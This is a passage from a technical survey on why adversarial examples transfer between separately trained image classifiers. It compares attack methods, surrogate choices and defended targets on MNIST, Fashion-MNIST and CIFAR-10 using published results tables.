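Alignment explains how an attack transfers between separately trained models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the models are aligned because they learn the same fragile patterns from the data. These patterns, which the paper calls non-robust features, predict the class of new photographs well, but a small change to the image can reverse them. People don't notice them, but ordinary training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label. If two models rely on the same pattern, an attack that reverses it fools both.

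Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such patterns:

1. Take each CIFAR-10 training image and choose a wrong class for it.
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the image with the wrong class. A person now sees a training set full of mislabelled pictures.
4. Train a new network on this set, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

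With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network was 63.3% accurate on the ordinary test set. When every image of a class received the same wrong label (every dog relabelled as one other animal, for instance), it was 43.7% accurate. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. Only the perturbations linked the images to their labels in a way that could help on the test set, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

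*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the attack in the random version can also add faint traces of ordinary, robust features, which explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the fixed-label version rules this out, because its robust features point to the wrong answer. The 43.7% from the fixed-label version is therefore the stronger evidence.

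To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. The sample is small, but the result is what we would expect if transfer comes from shared features.

#### The main objection

Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples can exist without shared features. He attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and each step moved the image towards a chosen wrong label on that network and towards the correct label on ten other ResNet-18s. He then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18, counting only the chosen wrong label as a success.

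| Targeted attack at 8/255 | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% |

Nakkiran's attack and ordinary PGD look equally strong on the network they were made for. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his own images, the new network classified only 2.5% of the ordinary test set correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on ordinary PGD images. The new network had therefore learned nothing useful about real photographs from his perturbations.

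This refutes the idea that *all* adversarial examples come from useful features. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed this, and that the new results strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, since the examples without useful features were the ones that failed to transfer. Their reply is convincing on transfer, because Nakkiran's experiment removes whatever the networks have in common and the examples then stop transferring.

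#### How general the shared features are

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features should be called features. They made CIFAR-10 images that kept only the non-robust features, then trained networks on them using either ordinary labelled training or one of three methods that learn without labels. They scored each result as a fraction of the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. In the worst of the four cases, non-robust features scored 0.307 and robust ones 0.791. Non-robust features worked well only with ordinary labelled training, so they look more like shortcuts for that task than real properties of the objects.

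A description of a transfer test should include how the models were trained. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network that had all learned from labels, but poorly between two ResNet-50s trained by different methods. Changing only the architecture, as most studies do, may therefore leave the surrogate and the target more alike than they appear.

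*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that robust classifiers, such as adversarially trained ones, are better sources of transferable examples than ordinary classifiers, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. The proposed reason is that ordinary networks respond to small patterns that are entangled with larger, more meaningful ones. The result agrees with Demontis and colleagues' preference for smooth surrogates.

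### Why the smallest perturbations transfer poorly

DeepFool, and Carlini–Wagner with κ = 0, stop just past the surrogate's class boundary, and the target's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. Suppose that, along the direction of the attack, the surrogate's boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 1.3 from some MNIST digit and the target's is at 2.0. DeepFool with its usual 2% overshoot stops at 1.33, where the target still classifies the digit correctly. A fixed-budget attack with ε = 2.5 goes past both boundaries.

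We can use the cosine formula to estimate how far past the surrogate's boundary an attack must go to fool the target. If both models begin with the same lead for the correct class and their gradients have the same length, the target's boundary is 1/cos θ times as far away as the surrogate's, or twice as far at a cosine of 0.5.

Demontis and colleagues therefore looked for perturbations within a fixed budget that make the surrogate misclassify as confidently as possible, and they describe it as widely accepted that such examples transfer better. Ranking DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and PGD by raw transfer rate mostly measures how large their perturbations are. An attack can even rank lower because it finds smaller perturbations, which are less likely to fool a second model. To compare the attacks fairly, a researcher can raise Carlini–Wagner's κ, or scale every perturbation to the same length,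 clip it, and check that it still fools the surrogate.

### Methods that raise transfer

A thorough white-box attack can transfer worse than a crude one. The table is based on Wang and colleagues' results for attacks computed on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. All the attacks except FGSM took ten steps. Their averages include the ResNet-50 itself, but the last column averages only the other 12 models, five of which are defended.

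| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Average on 12 other models |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| Momentum and one resized copy per step (DIM) | 98.7% | 45.6% |
| Momentum and several resized copies per step (DEM) | 99.9% | 65.5% |

The basic iterative method fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers less well than FGSM. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, in which the attack adapts to details of the surrogate that other models lack. The remaining methods all try to reduce this overfitting. All the averages probably include some errors that the models made before the attack, but these are the same for every row.

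#### Momentum

The momentum method keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of that total:

mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) ÷ ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁))

Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm keeps a single large gradient from dominating the running total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total carries over at each step.

Suppose μ = 1 and one pixel's scaled gradient over four steps is +3, +2, −1 and +2. The basic iterative method moves the pixel up twice, then down, then up again. With momentum, the running totals are +3, +5, +4 and +6, so the pixel moves up at every step. If the −1 came from a small bump in the surrogate's own loss, ignoring it does little harm to the attack and keeps the pixel moving in the direction that other models are more likely to share.

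#### Input transformations

Transformation methods ask for a change that still works when the picture looks slightly different. At each step, the attack

1. makes one or more copies of the current image and transforms each one, for example by shrinking it a little and padding the edges;
2. computes the loss on each copy, and traces the gradient back through the transformation to the original pixels;
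3. averages these gradients and takes the usual step.

A pattern that raises the loss only when it sits on particular pixels tends to cancel out in the average. Other versions shift the image, scale its brightness, or mix in a little of a picture from another class. The computation grows with the number of copies, so ten steps with five copies take 50 gradient evaluations. Most of these methods were developed on large photographs, and on the small datasets it is worth checking that the transformation preserves the label. Shifting a digit by two pixels keeps its label, but rotating it by 180 degrees turns a 6 into a 9.

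#### Ensembles of surrogates

An ensemble attack computes the gradient on several surrogates and follows their average, so that a step has to suit all of them. The cosine formula gives an idea of the gain. Suppose there are K surrogates with gradients of equal length, and every pair of gradients has the same cosine c, including each surrogate's with the target. The cosine between the average and the target's gradient is then

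c√K ÷ √(1 + (K − 1)c)

With c = 0.1, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.1, four give 0.18 and ten give 0.23. Adding more can't raise it above √c, or 0.32. With c = 0.5, four surrogates raise the cosine from 0.5 to 0.63, and the limit is 0.71. The first few extra surrogates therefore help most. Real surrogates are not this evenly spread, and several copies of one architecture probably resemble each other more than they resemble the target, which would reduce the gain.

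Nakkiran's attack is the same idea in reverse. It uses the other networks to *remove* the shared direction.

### Comparing transfer methods fairly

Wang and colleagues sort more than a hundred transfer attacks into six categories by what each one changes:

- **Gradient-based** attacks change how the steps follow the gradient, as momentum does.
- **Input transformation** attacks compute gradients on altered copies of the image.
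- **Advanced objective functions** replace cross-entropy, usually with a measure of how far the network's internal features have moved.
- **Model-related** attacks alter the surrogate's forward or backward pass.
- **Ensemble-based** attacks use several surrogates.
- **Generation-based** attacks train a second network to produce the perturbations.

Under the same settings, several newer methods were no better than older ones. Two gradient-based attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9% by Wang and colleagues' count, while an earlier method, VMI-FGSM, averaged 52.7%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which a paper leaves out the strongest earlier method of its own kind. Some papers on input transformations instead compared their methods with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker.

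Comparisons are also unfair when attacks use different amounts of computation. Zhao and colleagues compared five methods that use altered or noisy copies of the image, giving each the same number of copies. The oldest, random resizing and padding, came first every time. In Wang and colleagues' table, resizing scored 49.6% with one copy per step and 68.1% when it averaged several, while Admix, a later method, scored 56.6%. The two studies therefore agree once the number of copies is taken into account. Wang and colleagues gave all iterated attacks ten steps, however many gradients each step took, so their rankings partly reflect how much computation each method used.

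Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks reached their best transfer rates within ten steps, and that further steps sometimes lowered them. The white-box rule of adding steps until the result stops changing therefore doesn't apply to transfer attacks, and a fair test measures the transfer rate at several step counts. Choosing the best count from the target's errors would give the attacker information it isn't supposed to have. A third model, neither surrogate nor target, can be used to choose the step count and tune every other setting.

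The choice of targets can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Averaging over shifted copies did worse than random resizing on an undefended VGG-16 (57.9% against 71.0%), but better on a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model (32.3% against 19.9%).

Zhao and colleagues report that all 23 of their transfer attacks were more noticeable than PGD at the same ℓ∞ limit, and that the attacks varied greatly in how noticeable they were. Giving the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations next to each transfer rate shows whether a method transfers better because its perturbations have a better direction or because they are larger. Zhao and colleagues used only ImageNet because they considered transfer on MNIST and CIFAR well solved, so their ranking of the methods may not hold on these smaller datasets.

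## How well attacks transfer on each dataset

On all three datasets, PGD images made on one undefended network usually fool another but barely affect an adversarially trained one. The budgets are again 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 unless noted. Percentages are the target's robust accuracy unless the text calls them success rates. Where a paper gives only accuracies, success rates are calculated by assuming that images the target misclassified before the attack stay misclassified.

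### Separately trained copies on CIFAR-10

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern in the transfer tables that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. They trained narrow and wide ResNets on ordinary images, on FGSM examples or on PGD examples. They then made adversarial images on each kind of network and tested them on networks of every kind, trained separately from new random weights. PGD took seven steps.

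| Surrogate | Target | Before attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, undefended | Narrow, undefended | 92.7% | 32.9% | 6.6% |
| Wide, undefended | Narrow, undefended | 92.7% | 27.6% | 1.4% |
| Narrow, undefended | Wide, undefended | 95.2% | 34.9% | 10.9% |
| Narrow, PGD-trained | Narrow, undefended | 92.7% | 73.7% | 71.8% |
| Wide, undefended | Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 85.6% | 86.0% |
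| Narrow, PGD-trained | Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 73.3% | 72.1% |
| Wide, PGD-trained | Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

PGD examples made on one undefended copy of the narrow network caused another to misclassify 93% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 99% when they were made with the target's own gradients. For FGSM, the rates were 65% and 70%. An attacker who knows the architecture and the training images therefore loses very little by not having the weights.

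PGD images from an undefended surrogate had a success rate of only 1.5% against the wide PGD-trained network, lowering its accuracy by about a point. The success rate was 26.5% for images from a PGD-trained copy and 43% for white-box PGD with the same number of steps. A defence tested only with images from undefended networks will therefore look much stronger than it is. Attacks also transferred poorly in the other direction, as images from a PGD-trained narrow network left the undefended one with 71.8% accuracy.

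Mądry and colleagues used copies of one architecture because they considered this the likely worst case for a defender. Two copies differ only in the randomness of their training, so they tend to learn the same fragile patterns. A real attacker usually has to guess the target's design or training, and each wrong guess makes the surrogate less like the target. On MNIST, the input gradients of two undefended copies were somewhat correlated for the same image. When the copies were trained on FGSM examples, the correlation was weaker and transferred images caused fewer errors.

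A copy of the target network is close to the best surrogate for an attacker, but not always the best. The wide undefended network was a better surrogate than a narrow copy for attacking the narrow undefended network. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that changing the architecture lowered transfer for PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, which is the more usual result.

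Mądry and colleagues also concluded that larger networks reduce transfer. When PGD examples were transferred between PGD-trained copies of each network, the wide network kept 64.2% accuracy and the narrow one 57.7%. But the narrow network was less accurate before the attack, at 79.4%. Relative to each network's accuracy before the attack, the success rates are nearly the same, at 26.5% for the wide network and 27.3% for the narrow one.

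The transfer results between two undefended wide networks are hard to explain. PGD images made on one network reduced the accuracy of a separately trained copy to 0.0%, while white-box PGD reduced such a network's accuracy only to 4.1%. FGSM was also stronger in transfer, leaving 21.3% accuracy compared with 32.7% with white-box access. Partly masked gradients in the target could explain why the white-box attacks did worse, but the surrogate should have had the same problem. A comparison of attacks should not rely on these results.

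### Defended networks on MNIST

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CNN in three ways: using its own gradients, a separately trained copy, and a network with a different convolutional design. The CNN had 98.8% accuracy before any attack.

| Attack | Own gradients | Copy | Different design |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
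| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | 95.7% | – |
| PGD on the margin loss, κ = 0 | 94.0% | 97.0% | – |
| PGD on the margin loss, κ = 50 | 93.9% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The most compute-intensive PGD attack succeeded on 9.6% of the initially correct images with white-box access and on 3.1% when transferred from the copy. Increasing the number of gradient evaluations from 40 to 2,000 caused 390 more errors on the 10,000 test images in the white-box attack, but only 30 more in the transfer attack. Most of the additional adversarial examples were evidently specific to the network used to find them.

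FGSM, the weakest white-box attack, has the best transfer result in the table. When the adversarial examples were made on the network with the different design, FGSM caused 100 more errors in the target than 40-step PGD. This difference is larger than chance would explain, even if the two attacks fooled the target on entirely different images.

### The same attacks on all three datasets

Addepalli and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and momentum FGSM (the basic iterative method with momentum) as transfer attacks on all three datasets. Their paper is the main source for comparing Fashion-MNIST directly with the other two. The iterative attacks used 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

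Each dataset has two surrogates, one with the target's architecture and one with a different architecture. For the undefended targets, the PGD results from the same-architecture surrogate match the white-box results almost exactly, so the surrogate and the target may have been the same network. The table therefore uses only the surrogate with a different architecture. This is VGG-19 for CIFAR-10, where the target is a ResNet-18, and a small CNN called Net-A for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the target is the LeNet variant.

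| Target's accuracy | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Undefended target**, no attack | 99.2% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| FGSM | 29.9% | 34.7% | 36.1% |
| PGD | 4.6% | 27.1% | 16.9% |
| Momentum FGSM | 12.5% | 28.3% | 13.0% |
| **Adversarially trained target**, no attack | 99.3% | 87.4% | 82.7% |
| FGSM | 95.8% | 85.0% | 80.2% |
| PGD | 96.5% | 85.2% | 81.4% |
| Momentum FGSM | 95.6% | 85.0% | 80.5% |

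PGD's transfer success rates against the undefended targets are 95% on MNIST, 71% on Fashion-MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. White-box PGD broke nearly everything on all three datasets, so its success rate fell most in transfer on Fashion-MNIST. A tight budget doesn't obviously explain this, because the largest ℓ2 change that the budget allows is about seven times the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation on Fashion-MNIST and about six times on MNIST. Each dataset has only one pair of architectures, so the cause may simply be that Net-A and the LeNet variant learned less similar patterns from clothes than from digits.

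Momentum improved transfer only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the momentum attack was probably weaker than PGD even before transfer. With the surrogate that may be the target model itself, the momentum attack left 1.9% accuracy on MNIST and 4.7% on Fashion-MNIST, while PGD left less than 0.4% on both. Momentum's good results on ImageNet therefore don't imply that it helps on every small dataset.

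No attack in the table succeeded more than 4% of the time against the adversarially trained targets. The results agree closely with the older tables. On CIFAR-10, PGD images from undefended surrogates succeeded on 1.6% of the initially correct images here and on 1.5% in Mądry and colleagues' experiment, which used different networks.

When success rates are this low, the surrogate's gradients may contribute little. Addepalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence kept 80.4% accuracy on PGD images generated on VGG-19, about the same as the 79.8% it kept under random noise.

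#### When the same architecture is the worse surrogate

A surrogate with the target's architecture doesn't always produce the adversarial images that transfer best. The Mixup networks, which were trained on blended pairs of images, have the same architecture as the undefended targets in the table. PGD images from a surrogate with that architecture left the Mixup network with 58.3% accuracy on MNIST and 60.7% on Fashion-MNIST, while Net-A's images left it with only 31.4% and 49.1%. On CIFAR-10, the two surrogates were about equally effective, at 29.5% and 30.2%. When the training methods differ, a matching architecture may be no advantage, so it makes sense to try more than one surrogate architecture.

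#### A defence that transfer attacks miss

Transfer attacks did not reveal the weakness of one Fashion-MNIST network, which Addepalli and colleagues trained on FGSM examples. Its accuracy was 93.0% on ordinary images and slightly higher on adversarial images transferred from Net-A, with 94.4% under FGSM, 94.3% under PGD and 94.6% under momentum FGSM. White-box PGD cut its accuracy to 15.0%.

Judged only by these transfer attacks, the FGSM-trained network would beat the PGD-trained one by about nine points. This is probably because it learned to infer the correct label from the pattern that FGSM adds, and Net-A's patterns were similar enough to help it. The weakness of FGSM training was visible on the other datasets, where PGD images from the different surrogate lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 79.8% on MNIST and from 92.9% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10.

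*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that a model that survives a particular transfer attack may not be robust, because the attack's success depends heavily on how similar the model is to the one used to create the attack.

#### Surrogates that learn from the target

*Beware the Black-Box* also covers Fashion-MNIST, along with CIFAR-10, and trains the surrogate to imitate the target. The attacker sends training images to the defended model, replaces their original labels with the model's predictions, and trains a surrogate on the relabelled images. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to run attacks such as FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. For comparison, a simpler attacker trains a surrogate on the original labels and never queries the target.

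Seven of the nine defences in the study improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. These results shouldn't be ranked with those of the other experiments here, because the attacker has more access: building the surrogate requires the target's outputs. They do suggest that part of a defence's resistance can come from the attacker's poor choice of surrogate.

### DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and the size of the change

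*TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) measured how well PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner transfer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For the two smaller datasets, they trained ten copies of each network from different random starting weights and averaged the results over all 90 ordered pairs of copies. They used only images that both networks in a pair classified correctly. PGD took 40 steps of 0.01 with perturbations limited to 8/255, while the other two attacks had no limit on perturbation size.

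The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for undefended ResNet-18s trained with stochastic gradient descent. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial images fooling the surrogate that also fooled the target.

| Attack | Transfer rate | Average ℓ2 change | Average ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9% | 1.41 | 0.031 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 82.9% | 0.99 | 0.086 |
| DeepFool | 5.5% | 0.41 | 0.008 |
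| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 3.9% | 0.18 | 0.019 |

Raising κ from 0 to 30 made Carlini–Wagner's images transfer about 20 times as often, but also made the changes five to six times as large in ℓ2. Transfer rates were similar on CIFAR-100 for the same kind of network: 88.5% for PGD, 82.8% for Carlini–Wagner with κ = 30, 4.5% with κ = 0 and 4.3% for DeepFool.

These figures don't show that PGD finds better directions, because its ranking against the confident Carlini–Wagner attack depends on the norm. In ℓ2, Carlini–Wagner came close to PGD's transfer rate with a change 30% smaller. On VGG-11, another standard network, it transferred 95% of the time with a smaller ℓ2 change than PGD, which transferred 59% of the time. In ℓ∞, however, its average change to the ResNet-18 images was 0.086, or 22 brightness levels, which is over PGD's limit.

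Ravikumar and colleagues advise against DeepFool for transfer, because pushing it further past the boundary would defeat its purpose of finding a small change.

#### The same κ on different networks

A fixed κ doesn't make the attack equally strong on every network. When the ResNet-18s were trained with Adam, Carlini–Wagner with κ = 30 had a transfer rate of only 25%. The average ℓ2 change was 0.27, about a quarter of the earlier figure. These networks probably have larger logits, so a lead of 30 doesn't take the image as far past the boundary. An attacker who wants comparable results should therefore match the size of the change, not κ.

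The transfer rate can also be misleading because it ignores images that the attack failed to break on the surrogate. On the Adam-trained VGG-11 surrogate, PGD broke only about 3,290 images, while Carlini–Wagner broke nearly 8,280. PGD at 8/255 should break almost every image on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, so the cross-entropy gradient had probably vanished on many images. PGD's published transfer rate is 52%, but it would be about 20% if the images it failed to break counted as failures.

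#### Random starts and architectures

New random starting weights made little difference. For PGD between the ResNet-18s in the table, the standard deviation over pairs was only 1.1 percentage points. Two or three copies are therefore probably enough for an experiment of this kind. (Nakkiran's 52.1% for PGD between two ResNet-18s is much lower mainly because he required one particular wrong label.)

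Architecture mattered more, and attacks often transferred better in one direction between two architectures than in the other. On CIFAR-10, images made on VGG networks fooled ResNets more often than the reverse. Ravikumar and colleagues therefore recommend VGG networks as surrogates and regard ResNets as the easier targets. Targets that reduced the image to one or two bits per colour value were harder to fool.

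### Matching a defended target with a defended surrogate

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran the largest recent test on CIFAR-10 in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, first released in November 2025. They collected 190 defended and undefended models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and used the 181 that worked with all nine of their attacks. The CIFAR-10 targets were 12 undefended models and 66 defended ones from RobustBench, none of which also served as a surrogate in the main test.

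Three defended models served as surrogates, those with the worst, median and best white-box robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The table compares the median model with undefended surrogates for four of the attacks. Admix mixes a little of another picture into the input at each step, VNI-FGSM is a momentum attack that also uses gradients from nearby points, and LGV trains the surrogate further before attacking it.

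| Average accuracy of the targets | Undefended surrogate, undefended targets | Defended surrogate, undefended targets | Undefended surrogate, defended targets | Defended surrogate, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.0% | 94.0% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| AutoAttack | 3.4% | 83.5% | 86.1% | 75.0% |
| Admix | 3.7% | 74.2% | 83.5% | 72.2% |
| VNI-FGSM | 14.5% | 70.2% | 84.3% | 70.5% |
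| LGV | 1.6% | 8.1% | 84.7% | 81.4% |
| Average of all nine attacks | 22.6% | 73.2% | 85.2% | 78.7% |

VNI-FGSM lowered the defended targets' accuracy by 3.4 points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.2 points with the defended surrogate. The strongest of the nine attacks from undefended surrogates lowered it by only 4.6 points, so the choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of attack.

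Fenaux and colleagues correctly conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated transfer attacks by using only undefended surrogates, but the advantage of defended surrogates was not a new finding. The 2017 tables show it clearly, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) also found that its defended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models made stronger surrogates than undefended ones when attacking defended targets. Djilani (2024), in *RobustBlack*, reports that matching the robustness of surrogate and target can strongly affect success, and Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the same advantage between defended ImageNet models.

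Even the matched attack succeeds only about 20% of the time on defended CIFAR-10 models, below the 26.5% that plain PGD reached in 2017 between two copies of the same defended network. The newer targets are more varied and many have stronger defences, so the lower rate doesn't show that VNI-FGSM is worse than PGD.

LGV is an exception to the matching rule. Its examples from the defended surrogate reduced the accuracy of undefended targets to 8.1%, far lower than any other attack did. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that LGV's extra training, at a high learning rate and without adversarial examples, removes the surrogate's defence, so the attack effectively comes from an undefended model.

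An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence risks a weak attack by using an undefended surrogate. With VNI-FGSM, examples made on an undefended surrogate leave an undefended target with 14.5% accuracy but a defended one with 84.3%. Examples made on a defended surrogate leave both targets with about 70%.

#### How robust the surrogate should be

Choosing the most robust surrogate brought no clear benefit. Fenaux and colleagues took one defended CIFAR-10 model from each tenth of the robustness ranking and used each as a surrogate to attack the other defended models. For all nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and how well the attack transferred was between −0.5 and 0.5.

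They interpret this as no relationship, but with only ten surrogates, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship.

### Does the strongest white-box attack transfer best?

Among FGSM, PGD and momentum FGSM, the strongest white-box attack also transfers best to undefended targets on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10. In Addepalli and colleagues' results, PGD was strongest and transferred best on the first two datasets, although its lead over momentum FGSM on Fashion-MNIST was only about one point. On CIFAR-10, PGD and momentum FGSM both fooled the surrogate on practically every image, but momentum FGSM transferred better by four points.

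PGD transferred better than FGSM to undefended targets on all three datasets. That result doesn't hold on every larger dataset, since the basic iterative method transferred worse than FGSM in the ImageNet comparison described earlier.

When the target had a defence and the surrogate didn't, FGSM did slightly more damage than PGD on all three datasets, though the difference on Fashion-MNIST was only 17 images. With the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 surrogate that Mądry and colleagues used, PGD did more damage than FGSM, by about three points for the wide network.

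AutoAttack, the strongest standard white-box test, came second of nine on undefended CIFAR-10 targets, behind LGV. It came fourth when transferring from the median defended surrogate to defended targets. AutoAttack is designed to make the surrogate misclassify an image, and pushing the image further past the decision boundary doesn't improve its result. If all four of its attacks fail on an image, it returns the image unchanged, which can't fool the target either.

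On CIFAR-10, the clearest case of a stronger white-box attack transferring worse comes from changing the loss function. With white-box access to Mądry and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network, 30 steps of PGD on the margin loss reduced accuracy to 46.8%, while seven steps on cross-entropy reduced it to 50.0%. When the examples came from a separately trained copy, accuracy was 78.7% for the margin loss and 64.2% for cross-entropy. The margin-loss attack probably stopped strengthening each example once the copy misclassified it. This explanation fits the MNIST results, where raising the required margin κ to 50 slightly improved the attack's transfer.

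### Transfer rates side by side

The table below shows the main results, converted to attack success rates. Mądry and colleagues reported the results for the small CNN and the narrow and wide ResNets, and Addepalli and colleagues reported those for Net-A and VGG-19 surrogates. The results for ResNet-18 copies are from Ravikumar and colleagues, and those for groups of targets are from Fenaux and colleagues. "Trained" means adversarially trained with PGD, and "defended" models use various defences.

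| Dataset and attack | Surrogate | Target | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | Net-A, undefended | LeNet variant, undefended | 0.3 | 69.8% |
| MNIST, PGD | Net-A, undefended | LeNet variant, undefended | 0.3 | 95.3% |
| MNIST, PGD | Net-A, undefended | LeNet variant, trained | 0.3 | 2.8% |
| MNIST, PGD with 20 starts | small CNN, trained | copy, trained | 0.3 | 3.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Net-A, undefended | LeNet variant, undefended | 0.1 | 62.3% |
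| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | Net-A, undefended | LeNet variant, undefended | 0.1 | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | Net-A, undefended | LeNet variant, trained | 0.1 | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | narrow ResNet, undefended | copy, undefended | 8/255 | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | narrow ResNet, undefended | copy, undefended | 8/255 | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | VGG-19, undefended | ResNet-18, undefended | 8/255 | 81.7% |
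| CIFAR-10, PGD | ResNet-18, undefended | copy, undefended | 8/255 | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ResNet-18, undefended | copy, undefended | none (average ℓ2 0.41) | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | ResNet-18, undefended | copy, undefended | none (average ℓ2 0.18) | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | ResNet-18, undefended | copy, undefended | none (average ℓ2 0.99) | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | wide ResNet, undefended | wide ResNet, trained | 8/255 | 1.5% |
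| CIFAR-10, PGD | wide ResNet, trained | copy, trained | 8/255 | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | undefended | 12 undefended models | 8/255 | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM | undefended | 66 defended models | 8/255 | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM | median defended model | 66 defended models | 8/255 | 19.6% |

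## When a result on small images holds for larger photographs

An ImageNet photograph scaled to 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image and 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. MNIST digits are also almost purely black and white and have an empty border, and some well-known MNIST results depend on these features. CIFAR-10 images are small but otherwise resemble larger photographs, so results on them carry over more often than MNIST results do.

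### Thresholds on MNIST

The first layer of Mądry's robust MNIST network consists of three threshold filters, as described earlier. For a pixel value x, each filter computes

max(0, αx − β)

which stays at zero until x exceeds β/α. Suppose this threshold is 0.5. With ε = 0.3, an attack can raise a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, and the filter's output is still zero. The same is true of every pixel below 0.2. White pixels have less protection. Lowering one from 1 to 0.7 cuts the output from 0.5α to 0.2α, but the rest of the network can still see the stroke. Mądry and colleagues found only three working filters in each of two networks trained from different random weights, so the pattern was not an accident of one training run.

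A grey pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph has no such margin. At a budget of 8/255, an attack can raise a value of 0.48 to 0.51, which crosses the threshold. Most pixels are further from 0.5 than this, so a single threshold would still block most changes, but it would also reduce the photograph to pure black and white in each colour. Keeping more shades requires more thresholds, and each one adds values that a small change can push across. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the trade-off is as follows:

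| Shades kept per colour | Thresholds | Values within 8/255 of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 3 | 19% |
| 8 | 7 | 44% |
| 16 | 15 | 94% |

This may be why the CIFAR-10 networks that kept only one or two bits per colour value were harder to fool in Ravikumar and colleagues' transfer tests. MNIST is unusual because two shades are enough to read a digit.

Fashion-MNIST probably shares about half of this advantage. At ε = 0.1, rounding pixels to black or white at any threshold above 0.1 removes every change to the black background. The garment is grey, however, and if its brightness is spread evenly, a fifth of its pixels are within 0.1 of a threshold at 0.5, where an attack can flip them. Rounding would also remove the folds and collars that help distinguish a shirt from a pullover. Training a network on rounded Fashion-MNIST images and measuring its accuracy with and without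 an attack would be a simple, direct test.

### Whether MNIST was ever solved

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) compared Mądry's network with an ordinary CNN, a CNN that rounds every pixel to black or white, and two versions of their own model, ABS. They ran many attacks on each model and kept the smallest successful change for each image. They measured the size of the changes with the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms and with ℓ0, the number of changed pixels.

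Each cell below gives the median change needed, then the robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

| Model | No attack | ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | ℓ2, budget 1.5 | ℓ0, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 99.1% | 0.08, 0% | 1.1, 8% | 9, 19% |
| CNN with rounding | 98.5% | 0.34, 64% | 0.9, 3% | 11, 38% |
| Mądry's network | 98.8% | 0.34, 88% | 1.4, 35% | 4, 0% |
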